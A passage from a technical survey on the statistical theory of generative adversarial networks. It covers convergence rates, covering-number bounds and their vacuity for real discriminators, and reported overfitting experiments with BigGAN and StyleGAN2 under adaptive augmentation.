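The smoothness of the test functions does not help bound the noise term, which depends on both networks together. Huang and colleagues bound it with the pseudo-dimension of the composite class. This is the largest $P$ for which there are points $x_1,\dots,x_P$ and thresholds $c_1,\dots,c_P$ such that functions in the class produce all $2^P$ patterns of values above or below the thresholds at those points.

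The class $x\mapsto ax$ on the interval from 0 to 1 has pseudo-dimension 1. At $x=1$, the function lies above the threshold 0 for $a=1$ and below it for $a=-1$. With two points, the pattern changes at most twice as $a$ increases, so at most three of the four patterns occur. Allowing coefficients up to 1,000 instead of 1 doesn't change the pseudo-dimension, but a grid over the coefficients with the same spacing would need a thousand times as many points.

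Pseudo-dimension gives covering numbers through a standard inequality. If the outputs lie in an interval of length $c$, then on $m\ge P$ sample points

$$\log N(r)\le P\log\frac{e\,m\,c}{r\,P}.$$

Putting this into Dudley's integral shows that the expected value of $e_m$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{P\log m/m}$. For a ReLU network with $p$ parameters and depth $L$, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order $pL\log p$.

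With the network sizes above, the noise term is no larger than $n^{-\gamma/k}$ if

$$m\gtrsim n^{2+2\gamma/k}\log^6n .$$

For CIFAR-10 and $\gamma=1$, that is about $4\times10^{15}$ noise samples, with the hidden constant set to 1. The exponent of $n$ is about 2 because the theorem allows a generator with up to about $n$ layers. If both depths stay fixed, the same calculation gives only $n^{1+2\gamma/k}\log^6n$, or about $8\times10^{10}$ samples.

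### The resulting rate

With these choices, Theorem 5 shows that if the data lie in the unit cube, the noise has a density and $m$ is large enough, the expected value of $d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\nu)$ is at most the optimisation error plus a term of the same order as the sampling error $d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\mu_n)$ above. The true distribution needs no density, smoothness or special shape, and the noise may have far fewer dimensions than the data. A further theorem extends the rate to distributions with tails that decay exponentially. By McDiarmid's inequality, a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ adds only the term $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$ when the means over the generator's output are exact.

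According to Jiao and colleagues, no method can improve on this rate for all distributions on the cube, apart from the logarithm at $\gamma=k/2$. But a generator that returned random training images would achieve the rate too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof makes both classes large enough for the GAN to do no worse than the empirical distribution. With exact means, the proof also implies that an accurately trained generator stays within order $n^{-\gamma/k}$ of the training sample, so the proof can't show that the GAN has learned anything beyond that sample.

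### The cost of dimension

At the rate $n^{-1/k}$, halving the error takes $2^k$ times as much data. In dimension $k=25$, the factor is about 34 million. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, where $k=3072$, it has 925 digits.

One way to get a better rate is to measure the error with smoother test functions than the Wasserstein distance uses. For $k=25$, halving the error bound takes 32 times as much data with test functions of smoothness 5, and 4 times as much with smoothness 13 or more. Smoother test functions are less sensitive to fine detail, so they can miss differences that the Wasserstein distance would detect.

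If the data themselves have a simpler structure, the rate can improve without changing the distance. Huang and colleagues measure the dimension of a set by how many balls of radius $r$ are needed to cover it. If the number grows like $r^{-k_*}$ as $r$ shrinks, the set has Minkowski dimension $k_*$. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a smooth surface dimension 2, whatever the dimension of the space around them. On such a set, the covering number of the test functions depends on $k_*$ instead of $k$, and the rate becomes

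$$\big(n^{-\gamma/k_*}+n^{-1/2}\big)\log n .$$

The data may also contain independent noise of total variance $V$ around the set. For $\gamma=1$ this noise adds at most $2\sqrt V$ to the bound, and more data does not reduce this term, so the theorem is useful only if the data lie very close to the set. Jiao and colleagues also assume explicitly that the set can be covered by at most a constant times $r^{-k_*}$ balls of radius $r$, because the Minkowski dimension alone allows the number of balls to grow slightly faster.

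Low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of training samples needed, but not the size of the networks. The discriminator still has to approximate test functions throughout the cube, and its width times depth is now of order $n^{k/(2k_*)}\log^2n$. If CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of 25, the exponent is about 61 and the required product is more than $10^{288}$. The theorem shows that low-dimensional structure can make the data sufficient, but the network it requires is too large to build.

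Smoothness of the distribution improves the rate further. If the data have a density of smoothness $\beta$ on a surface of dimension $k_*$, the best possible rate is

$$n^{-(\beta+\gamma)/(2\beta+k_*)}$$

or $n^{-1/2}$, whichever is slower. The table gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the Wasserstein error ($\gamma=1$), ignoring logarithms.

| Intrinsic dimension | No smoothness | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=5$ |
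|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 25 | 10 |
| 25 | 34 million | 11,600 | 813 | 57 |

The GAN of Theorem 5 cannot benefit from smoothness, because its generator imitates the training sample, which consists of isolated points. Huang and colleagues therefore train the generator to match a smoothed version of the sample. This gives the best possible rate for densities on the whole cube. However, the generator has on the order of $n^{48}$ weights for $k=25$ and $\beta=\gamma=1$, and ordinary GAN training uses the images themselves, not a smoothed distribution.

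### Smaller networks learn smooth distributions faster

*Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard, 2023) obtains the faster rate without smoothing the training sample. It assumes that each data point is $g^\star(u)$, where $u$ is uniform on a torus of dimension $k_*$ (a cube with opposite faces joined) and $g^\star$ is an unknown map of smoothness $\beta+1$. The map has one more degree of smoothness than the density because the density depends on the map's first derivatives.

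Their estimator is minimax optimal if its worst expected error over all such maps is at most a constant $C$ times the smallest worst-case error that any procedure can achieve:

$$\sup_{g^\star}\mathbb E\,d_\gamma(\mu,\hat\nu)\le C\,\inf_T\,\sup_{g^\star}\mathbb E\,d_\gamma(\mu,T).$$

Here $T$ ranges over all ways of turning $n$ samples into a distribution, and $C$ must not depend on $n$. Stéphanovitch and colleagues prove this for $1\le\gamma\le\beta+1$, up to powers of $\log n$, using a 2023 lower bound by Tang and Yang. The definition concerns only the rate, so $C$ can depend on the dimensions and on $\beta$, and it may be enormous.

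Here, unlike in Theorem 5, an optimal generator cannot memorise its training data, because the training sample approaches a smooth distribution only at the rate $n^{-\gamma/k_*}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With $k_*=25$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a generator that copies its data needs 34 million times as much data to halve its error, while an optimal one needs 813 times as much.

The improvement comes from their Theorem 3.1, which trades approximation error against covering numbers. The generator's approximation error $A_{\mathcal G}$ is the distance $d_\gamma$ from the true distribution to the best one in the generator class. The discriminator's approximation error $A_{\mathcal F}$ is the most by which $d_{\mathcal F}$ underestimates $d_\gamma$ between the true distribution and any generated one. Writing $N_{\mathcal G}$ and $N_{\mathcal F}$ for covering numbers at radius $1/n$, and assuming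 $k_*>2\gamma$, the expected distance is at most

$$A_{\mathcal G}+A_{\mathcal F}+C\min_{0<r\le1}\left\{\Big(r+\frac1n\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(nN_{\mathcal G}N_{\mathcal F})}{n}}+\frac{1+r^{\,1-k_*/(2\gamma)}}{\sqrt n}\right\}.$$

The last term has the form of Dudley's integral for smooth functions, stopped at radius $r$. Stopping there usually adds a multiple of $r$ to the bound. Here the remaining differences, of size about $r$, belong to network classes with finite covers, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound reduce this addition to $r$ times a square root. This improves the bound only if the logarithm of the covering numbers is well below $n$.

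If the logarithm is of order $n^{k_*/(2\beta+k_*)}$, choosing $r=n^{-\gamma/(2\beta+k_*)}$ makes both terms equal to the optimal rate. For a million samples with $k_*=25$, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ and all constants set to 1, the logarithm is about 149,000, the radius is 0.62 and both terms are 0.24. The copying generator's rate, $n^{-\gamma/k_*}$, gives 0.58. If the logarithm were as large as $n$, as it would be for Huang and colleagues' networks, the square root would be at least 1 and the bound would only match the copying generator's rate.

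Small covers limit how well the classes can approximate. Stéphanovitch and colleagues prove that any class approximating all functions of smoothness $\eta$ on the torus to within $a$ must have covers whose logarithm is at least of order $a^{-k_*/\eta}$. With the permitted covers, the generators' pointwise error for the worst $g^\star$ is therefore at least of order $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+k_*)}$, which is the target rate for the Wasserstein distance. The target rate is faster for smoother test functions, but rapid, fine-scale errors in the generator have little effect on the corresponding distance $d_\gamma$, so it can still be small enough.

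The generators are built from wavelets, which are localised waves at increasingly fine scales. A smooth function has small coefficients at fine scales, so one can drop every scale below $n^{-1/(2\beta+k_*)}$. Small networks with tanh or squared-ReLU activations compute the remaining wavelets, and a final layer adds them up. The article gives the number of wavelets as order $n^{k_*}\log n$, but the cut-off leaves only order $n^{k_*/(2\beta+k_*)}$, which agrees with the covering number.

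### Choosing the discriminators

Discriminators act on the full $k$-dimensional space, where the limit on covering numbers is far more restrictive. For a million images with $k=3072$ and the same smoothness and intrinsic dimension as before, a class within this limit could approximate Lipschitz functions only to within about 0.996, with constants set to 1, which is no better than using the zero function. The discriminator class therefore cannot contain good approximations to every test function. Stéphanovitch and colleagues give two ways round this.

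For their general theorem, Stéphanovitch and colleagues take a finite cover of the generators and build a discriminator class containing, for each pair in the cover, the test function that best separates the two distributions. The covering number of this class is at most the square of the generators' covering number, so its logarithm at most doubles. This construction is an extreme form of Bai and colleagues' idea of designing discriminators for a particular class of generators. The theorem allows data with corners, self-intersections and even isolated points of positive probability, but Stéphanovitch and colleagues say that the class can't be computed. With a million samples, it could contain about $e^{297{,}000}$ functions, each the solution of a separate optimisation problem.

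The second solution uses explicit networks but assumes more about the data. The map $g^\star$ must be one-to-one, must not shrink any direction too much, and must produce a surface without corners or near-intersections. These conditions give the data a smooth density on the surface. A similar condition on the generators stops them from mapping distant points on the torus too close together, and Stéphanovitch and colleagues suggest enforcing it with a penalty during training. As with Bai and colleagues' invertible generators, the assumptions exclude some forms of collapse in advance. They also require the surface to be a deformed torus, and there is no particular reason to expect real image collections to have that shape.

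On such surfaces, the distance for very smooth test functions controls the Wasserstein distance. If $d_{\beta+1}$ is small enough, then up to logarithms

$$d_\gamma\lesssim(d_{\beta+1})^{(\beta+\gamma)/(2\beta+1)} .$$

For $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the exponent is 3/5. The discriminators can then approximate functions of smoothness $\beta+1$ instead of all Lipschitz functions. If $\beta+1$ exceeds $k_*/2$, the proof uses smoothness $k_*/2$, beyond which the rate stays at $n^{-1/2}$. With these discriminators, a single trained GAN achieves the optimal rate for every $\gamma$ from 1 to $\beta+1$.

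A weaker discriminator thus gives a better guarantee for the Wasserstein distance. If the discriminators could compute every Lipschitz function, they would distinguish the sample's isolated points from any smooth distribution and push the generator towards those points. Liang showed in 2021 that in this case the rate drops to $n^{-1/k_*}$ for $k_*>2$. Smoother discriminators barely distinguish the sample from a smooth distribution, so the data need no smoothing beforehand.

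The proof covers the composite functions for one generator at a time, because the cover of these discriminators on the full space is still too large. Only the discriminators' values on that generator's $k_*$-dimensional surface then matter, which reduces the logarithm of the cover's size to about $n^{k_*/(2\beta+k_*)}$. The estimator uses one noise sample per training example, far fewer than in Theorem 5.

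Stéphanovitch and colleagues call this GAN tractable, which is fair compared with the discriminators of their general theorem. However, the number of wavelets in the discriminator still grows like $n^{k/(2\beta+k_*)}$ when $\beta+1\le k_*/2$. For CIFAR-10, with $k_*=25$ and $\beta=2$, this is more than $10^{497}$. The theorem shows that a GAN with explicitly defined networks can in principle achieve the optimal rate, but a practical network would have to exploit the shape of the data in some other way.

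The rates hold for data measured with error only if the errors are no larger than the rate itself. If the data contain Gaussian noise of fixed size, no method can locate the underlying surface at a rate faster than order $1/\log n$.

### Training data from a deterministic process

All of these results assume independent training samples. Simulations of turbulence and other chaotic systems often produce a single long trajectory, in which each state determines the next. Many separate runs would give independent samples, but each run wastes computing time before the flow settles into its typical behaviour. Kühl and Gottschalk (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes*, prove that one trajectory can be enough.

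A simple example of such a system is Arnold's cat map, which sends a point $(x,y)$ of the unit square to $(2x+y,\,x+y)$ and keeps only the fractional parts. Each step stretches distances in one direction by a factor of about 2.6, so an error of one billionth grows to the size of the square in about 22 steps. The map is deterministic, but a function's average along almost every trajectory approaches its average over the square. This property, called ergodicity, implies that the GAN's error eventually vanishes, but it does not determine how fast.

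To get a rate, Kühl and Gottschalk need a substitute for McDiarmid's inequality. Chazottes and Gouëzel proved one for a broad class of chaotic systems that return quickly enough to a well-behaved region. For the cat map and similar systems, one of its conditions relies on a result that specialists regard as known, but Kühl and Gottschalk found no explicit statement of it. The decomposition again has four terms: a model error for each network, the data error and the noise error. The error measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

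The true density must be smooth and bounded away from zero. The generators are smooth one-to-one maps of the cube with smooth inverses. This excludes memorisation, so the divergence can be small. With suitably chosen classes of smooth functions, both model errors are zero. The noise is still independent, and its error follows from the usual argument.

The new inequality applies to functions that change only a little when a data point moves slightly. Kühl and Gottschalk therefore need a finer cover of the discriminators, in which each discriminator is close to some member of the cover in both its values and its first derivatives. If the generators have smoothness $q$, the logarithm of the size of this cover at radius $r$ grows at most like $r^{-k/(q-2)}$. If $q>2+k/2$, Dudley's integral is finite down to radius 0, and the divergence is almost surely at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n/n}$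 for all sufficiently large $n$, the same rate as for independent data.

By Pinsker's inequality, the Wasserstein distance on the unit cube is at most $\sqrt{2k}$ times the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For this rate, the theorem requires the generators and the true density to be extremely smooth. For images with $k=3072$, their smoothness must be above 1,538. The result also concerns infinite-dimensional classes of functions, which networks can only approximate. It shows that dependence between samples need not slow learning, but it gives no guarantee for a GAN trained on turbulence images.

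### Wasserstein guarantees and what training computes

Stéphanovitch and colleagues compare their Wasserstein guarantees with those of several other methods. In 2020, Chen and colleagues analysed ReLU GANs for data on a linear subspace. In 2022, Chae obtained a faster rate with discriminators that best separate pairs of generators. Divol achieved the optimal rate the same year without a GAN, by fitting local polynomials to the surface and then estimating the density on it. The table compares the methods' rates and the data they need to halve the error for $k_*=25$ and $\beta=2$, ignoring logarithms, optimisation error and measurement noise.

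| Result | Assumption about the data | Wasserstein rate | Data to halve the error | Main practical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | On a linear subspace | $n^{-1/(k_*+2)}$ | 134 million times | Exact minimisation |
| Huang and colleagues | On a set of dimension $k_*$ | $n^{-1/k_*}$ | 34 million times | Discriminator size grows with $n^{k/(2k_*)}$ |
| Chae | Smooth map from $k_*$ dimensions | $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+k_*)}$ | 23,000 times | A best test function for every pair of generators |
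| Stéphanovitch and colleagues, general | Smooth map from $k_*$ dimensions | $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+k_*)}$ | 813 times | A best test function for every pair of generators |
| Stéphanovitch and colleagues, explicit networks | Smooth one-to-one map | $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+k_*)}$ | 813 times | Wavelets throughout the $k$-dimensional space |
| Divol | Smooth density on a surface | $n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+k_*)}$ | 813 times | Surface fitting in high dimension |

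Some uses of a generator require convergence but no particular rate. Lin and Han (2026), in *Generative bootstrap processes*, study a method that estimates the uncertainty of a statistic by recomputing it on samples from a fitted generator. The method requires the covariances between bounded functions to be correct in the limit. This holds for bounded functions that are continuous except on a set of probability zero if the Wasserstein distance tends to zero. The method also requires the resampled means of similar functions to stay close, which Wasserstein convergence alone does not guarantee. Lin and Han verify the conditions for Wasserstein GANs, diffusion models, flow matching and triangular normalising flows.

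Practical GAN training is not known to compute the estimator in any of these theorems. It uses weight clipping or gradient penalties instead of an exact limit on the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, and Huang and colleagues leave the effect of such penalties open. They also point out that larger networks may be harder to train, so the growth that reduces approximation error could increase optimisation error.

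## The bounds compared with trained GANs

The bounds with explicit constants are all vacuous at the size of a real network. For a discriminator with 1.8 million weights and 50,000 training images, the smallest of four published bounds on the excess distance is about 75 and the largest is 11 million, although the distance can't exceed 2. The true gap is not always small, since real discriminators overfit in experiments, sometimes almost completely.

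### Four bounds for one discriminator

The test case is a fully connected ReLU network with 512 inputs, six hidden layers of 512 neurons and one output, so the depth is $L=7$. The six large weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, and the output weights form a vector of length 1. Every spectral norm is therefore 1, which gives $S=1$. Since inputs have length at most 1, the outputs lie between −1 and 1, and no two distributions can be more than 2 apart. Training uses $n=50{,}000$ examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and unlimited noise samples.

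Counting every layer as a full 512 × 512 matrix, as in the theorems, gives $p=w^2L=1{,}835{,}008$ weights. This is modest for an image discriminator. The convolutional network that Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 2.9 million weights, based on the layer sizes in *On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control*.

Each theorem covers a class of networks. The table uses the smallest class of each kind that contains the test network, so the norm limits equal the norms of that network's matrices. The table gives the main term of each bound on the excess distance and omits the confidence terms and the optimisation error. The size term replaces $p$ in constant × $\sqrt{\text{size term}/n}$.

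| Bound | Size term | Arithmetic for 50,000 samples | Value | Samples for a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | $7\times512^2=1.8$ million | $\sqrt{32\times36.7\times4.84}$ | 75 | $5\times10^8$ |
| Spectral norms | $7\times512^2=1.8$ million | $48\sqrt{36.7\times13.46}$ | 1,067 | $1.2\times10^{11}$ |
| Norm-based cover | $385^3=57$ million | Requires $n\ge6.8\times10^9$ | None | $5\times10^{13}$ |
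| Frobenius norms | $21\times512^6=3.8\times10^{17}$ | $4\sqrt{3.8\times10^{17}/50{,}000}$ | 11 million | $6\times10^{18}$ |

The number 36.7 is $p/n$, the number of weights per training image.

The first row is the theorem of Arora and colleagues. Without the unspecified constant and the logarithm in its statement, the theorem requires $p/\varepsilon^2=1.8\times10^8$ samples for a gap of $\varepsilon=0.1$. The test network's weights form a vector of length at most 55.4, and rescaling this vector to length 1 gives a Lipschitz constant of $\Lambda=147$. With this value and the constants from the proof, the same gap requires $6.7\times10^{10}$ samples. The proof keeps every discriminator's mean on the real data within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true value. This also limits the excess distance to $\varepsilon$, so the entry is comparable with the others.

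This comparison uses the corrected logarithm, $\log(1+2LSn)$, in the spectral bound of Jiang and colleagues. With the logarithm printed in their preprint, the bound is 972 and falls below 1 at about $8\times10^{10}$ samples.

For the norm-based bound of Zhang and colleagues, the relevant quantity is the (2,1) norm, which is 512 for each orthogonal matrix and 1 for the output vector. Since $512^{2/3}=64$, the sum over the layers is $6\times64+1=385$, and

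$$Q=\sqrt{\log(2\times512^2)}\times385^{3/2}\approx27{,}400 .$$

The theorem requires $\sqrt n\ge3Q$, which means at least about 7 billion samples. At that sample size, its main term is 16, still eight times the largest possible distance.

The last row is the discriminator part of Ji and colleagues' bound, which for this network contains the norm product $512^3$, or about 134 million.

### How much is due to loose constants

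The first two bounds count the same weights, but the second is 14 times as large. Most of the difference comes from Dudley's integral, whose constant of 12 becomes 48 in the bound on the excess distance. The proof also replaces the integrand by its largest value. Integrating numerically instead gives about 550.

Going back to a single cover improves the bound more. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the cover from the spectral proof, with the best choice of radius, gives a bound of about 32 for 50,000 samples. This bound falls below 1 at about 110 million samples, roughly a thousandth of the number required with the spectral theorem. For a network of this size, the most elementary proof therefore gives the best bound of those considered here.

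Better constants alone would not make the bound informative, though. Even without constants or logarithms, $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 6.1, three times the largest possible distance. For the convolutional network with 2.9 million weights, it is 7.7. A bound of this form can be informative only when the number of samples exceeds about a quarter of the number of weights, and the constants raise that threshold much further.

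The elementary bound becomes informative with enough data. For an existing collection of 292 million images, it limits the test network's excess distance to 0.64. However, the GANs that researchers have trained on that collection are far larger than the test network.

### Why flat singular values hurt the Frobenius bound

The singular values of a $512\times512$ orthogonal matrix are all 1. Its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, is therefore 1, but its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, is $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$.

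A limit of 22.6 on the Frobenius norm also allows matrices with one singular value of 22.6 and the rest 0. Applying six such matrices in sequence can multiply the length of a vector by 134 million. The Frobenius theorem must cover networks built from such matrices, even though the test network never produces an output above 1.

The bound is therefore not absurd for its own class, where it is only 8% of the largest output allowed. It is useless for a network whose weights are spread evenly over many directions, because such a network stretches its inputs far less than its Frobenius norms permit.

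Suppose that each of the six matrices has $q$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest 0. The main term is then $0.082\,q^3$, which is 0.08 for $q=1$, 0.66 for $q=2$ and 2.2 for $q=3$, so the bound is already vacuous at $q=3$. A discriminator with such a small $q$ could pass only a few features of an image from each layer to the next. The main term stays below the spectral bound up to $q=23$.

Trained discriminators can be close to the unfavourable case. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the divergence regulariser produced singular values between 0.78 and 1. If the test network's matrices had singular values distributed like that, the Frobenius bound would fall only from 11 million to about 8 million. The regulariser pushes the singular values towards this pattern, so other training methods can give lower Frobenius norms.

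The norm-based cover has a related problem. Orthogonal matrices have the largest (2,1) norm possible for their spectral norm, and the size term contains the cube of the depth. For this bound, though, concentrating the weights is not enough, because even if every layer had a (2,1) norm of 1, the smallest possible with spectral norm 1, the bound for 50,000 samples would be about 16.

### BigGAN's discriminator

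BigGAN is a large GAN that produces images of a requested category. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The generator and discriminator both used spectral normalisation. The discriminator's loss approached zero during training and jumped when training collapsed, so the researchers suspected that the discriminator was memorising the training images.

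They tested this by running discriminators from before the collapse on real images from ImageNet's training and validation sets. The discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50–55% of the validation images. The result was the same for every form of regularisation they tried.

The drop in accuracy from 98% on training images to about 50% on validation images is clear evidence of memorisation. Brock and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe the validation accuracy as no better than random guessing, because the validation set contains only real images. A discriminator that accepts half of the new real images and rejects nearly all the generated ones still distinguishes the two groups. It would be doing no better than chance only if it also accepted about half of the generated images.

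The generator did not appear to copy training images. Brock and colleagues searched for each sample's nearest training images in the same category, comparing both pixels and the features of trained classifiers, and the images they found looked clearly different from the sample. Interpolating between noise inputs also produced convincing intermediate images. Majhi and Bagchi likewise found no copies in the small GANs they examined. A discriminator can memorise the training set without the generator reproducing it, since the generator only receives the discriminator's output on its own samples.

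Attempts to reduce the memorisation made the images worse. Both a smaller discriminator and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, degraded training. A penalty on the discriminator's gradient prevented collapse, but lowered the Inception score by 45% at its usual strength and by 20% at a tenth of that strength. Brock and colleagues conclude that a discriminator doesn't have to generalise, as long as it gives the generator a useful signal.

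Training on the collection of 292 million images, a subset of Google's JFT-300M, stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas training on ImageNet tended to collapse without heavy regularisation. On this larger data set, doubling the number of channels in every layer improved the FID, computed with an image classifier trained on JFT-300M, from 23.5 to 13.8. The same change brought no benefit on ImageNet. This difference is what one would expect if overfitting limits the useful size of the networks.

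### What happens as the data shrink

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, varied the amount of training data by training StyleGAN2 on random subsets of FFHQ (70,000 face photographs, used at 256 × 256 pixels) and of a collection of cat photographs. Each run had a new subset, image order and set of starting weights. They always computed the FID from 50,000 generated images and the whole collection, even when they had trained on only a small part of it.

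Every run began the same way, but the FID eventually stopped improving and began to worsen, sooner when there was less data. Without augmentation, image quality and variety were generally poor with fewer than 30,000 training images.

The discriminator's scores show what went wrong. At first, the scores for training images and generated images overlapped. They then drifted apart, and the FID began to deteriorate at about the point where the overlap became too small. Meanwhile, the scores for held-out real images moved towards those for generated images. Karras and colleagues measure this with the ratio

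$$r_v=\frac{\bar f_{\text{train}}-\bar f_{\text{new}}}{\bar f_{\text{train}}-\bar f_{\text{gen}}},$$

where the three terms are the discriminator's mean scores on training images, held-out real images and generated images. A value of 0 means that the discriminator treats new real images like training images, and a value of 1 means that it treats them like generated ones. For example, if the mean scores are 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated images, $r_v$ is ¾. The discriminator reports a difference of 4 between real and generated images, but on new real images the difference is only 1.

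The numerator is directly related to the bounds. For every discriminator $f$ in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\mu_n}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]\;\le\;d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu_n),$$

because the right side is the largest such difference. A trained discriminator that scores its training images higher than new ones therefore gives a lower limit for the sampling error, apart from the random error in the held-out average. If $r_v$ is close to 1, the sampling error is at least about as large as the whole distance that the discriminator measures during training. Generalisation in the sense of the theorems has then failed.

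### A remedy that leaves the bounds unchanged

Karras and colleagues reduced the overfitting by randomly transforming both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator, for example by shifting them, rotating them or changing their colours. If the program skips each transformation often enough, the generator can match the transformed real images only by producing correct untransformed ones. For example, if the program always rotates faces by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the discriminator has no information about which way up they should be. Upright faces remain the most common if it rotates only some of them, so the generator has to produce mostly upright faces too.

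The program adjusts the probability $p_a$ of each transformation during training. It could use $r_v$ for this, but when there are few images, holding some back for validation removes much-needed training data. The standard version instead uses the average sign of the scores on training images, with a target of 0.6, which means 80% of the training images get a positive score. BigGAN's training accuracy of 98% corresponds to a value of 0.96.

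The best amount of augmentation depended on the sample size. With 2,000 images, strong augmentation gave the best results. With 10,000, it was less helpful, and with 140,000 (all the faces and their mirror images), every type of augmentation made the results worse. This suggests that overfitting was a minor problem at the largest size.

The table compares StyleGAN2 with and without adaptive augmentation, trained from scratch on small datasets. The differences show how much overfitting had worsened the results. The kernel inception distance (KID) resembles the FID but has no systematic error in small samples. Lower values are better for both.

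| Training images | Number | FID without | FID with | 1,000 × KID without | 1,000 × KID with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum art | 1,336 | 57.3 | 18.2 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.7 | 15.7 | 89.8 | 2.9 |
| Dogs | About 5,000 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Cats | About 5,000 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Wild animals | About 5,000 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation improved the FID from 8.3 to 5.3 without category labels and from 7.0 to 3.5 with them. Karras and colleagues conclude that even this dataset of 50,000 images is limited.

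None of the four bounds explains these improvements. Augmentation changes neither the number of weights nor the limits on their norms, and averaging a discriminator over random transformations can't increase the covering number. A bound computed from the architecture and the sample size is therefore the same with and without augmentation, as long as the transformations don't increase the norms of the inputs. The bounds are also about the same for the dogs, cats and wild animals, which have similar sample sizes, although augmentation helps by very different amounts on the three. This is because the bounds hold for every distribution on the ball, so they aren't any smaller for an easy one.

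Karras and colleagues report that overfitting no longer occurred with adaptive augmentation, and the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) repeats this conclusion. The smallest face subset, with 2,000 images, is a partial exception. The program eventually transformed nearly every image, and the FID began to worsen once $p_a$ passed about 0.5. At such high probabilities, some transformations start to appear in the generated images.

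### Accuracy, mean scores and image quality

The experiments use three kinds of measurement, and only the difference in mean scores corresponds to the quantity in the theorems.

The gap between a discriminator's accuracy on training and held-out images does not determine the gap between its mean scores, or vice versa, because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls. Suppose the threshold is 0, all training images score 0.01, and half of the held-out images score 0.01 and the other half −0.01. The accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but the mean score falls by only 0.01. If instead all training images score 1 and all held-out images score 0.2, the accuracy stays at 100% while the mean falls by 0.8.

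BigGAN's score gap was probably also large. Its discriminator trains with the hinge loss, which is zero only if real images score at least 1 and generated images at most −1. A loss near zero means that nearly all training images score close to 1 or higher, whereas about half of the held-out images scored below 0. The mean scores could still agree if the other held-out images scored unusually high, but that seems unlikely.

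A gap in mean scores, such as the 0.03 to 0.06 that Ji and colleagues measured for DCGAN, is measured with a single trained discriminator rather than the best one in the class. A large gap therefore proves that the sampling error is large, but the error can also be large when the measured gap is small.

Image-quality scores such as the FID also depend on the approximation and optimisation errors, so a more suitable architecture or more stable training can improve the FID without changing generalisation.

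The FID can also reward copying. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that only returns its training images, using random subsets of the faces. With 20,000 or more images, its FID was negligible. With 1,000 images, its FID was no better than that of the GAN with adaptive augmentation, so the measure did not distinguish them. The copying generator's error comes entirely from the small sample, since its images are real photographs.

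### Tests of the predicted trends

The main terms of the bounds decrease as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The experiments on subsets support a decrease with $n$, because with more data overfitting begins later and augmentation stops being useful. BigGAN's greater stability on JFT-300M also supports this, although JFT-300M differs from ImageNet in content as well as size. These results don't establish the rate, which could be tested directly by training the same architecture on, say, 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 images and checking whether the gap in mean scores halves at each step.

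Such a test would have to specify when to measure the gap. In the runs on small subsets, the gap started near zero and grew during training, while the sample size and architecture stayed the same. A bound for a fixed class has one value for the entire run. It must cover the overfitted discriminator at the end, so it can't describe the better one from earlier.

The predicted dependence on norms is largely untested. All four bounds grow in proportion to the scale of the discriminator's outputs, at least until a limit on the outputs takes effect. BigGAN's validation accuracy stayed at 50–55% under every regulariser, but this does not contradict the theory, because multiplying all scores by 0.1 reduces the score gap and the bound tenfold and leaves the accuracy unchanged. The comparison of spectral methods by Jiang and colleagues does not settle the question either, because it kept the norms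 about the same and measured only image quality.

Karras and colleagues also tried spectral normalisation and a gradient penalty as remedies for limited data, but adaptive augmentation gave significantly better FIDs than either. Controlling the norms was therefore not the most effective remedy. Testing the bounds, however, would require measuring the generalisation gap under each method.

The theory predicts a smaller gap for a narrower discriminator, since halving $w$ halves the main term of the spectral bound. Karras and colleagues scaled the number of channels in every discriminator layer by a common factor and trained each version three times. Shrinking the discriminator generally made the FID worse and did not prevent overfitting. This is evidence against using the bound to choose a discriminator, but not against the bound itself, because a smaller discriminator may have a somewhat smaller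 gap and still overfit. It also gives the generator less information.

Results on depth and image quality are mixed. A version of BigGAN with four times as many layers improved the FID at 128 × 128 pixels from 8.7 to 5.7, but it also used a different residual block. When Brock and colleagues instead doubled the depth by adding blocks of the original design, performance fell. Neither result isolates the discriminator's depth or measures its gap on held-out images, so they can't distinguish the factor of $\sqrt L$ in the spectral bound from the factor of $L^{3/2}$ in the norm-based one.

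## Bounds that take account of training

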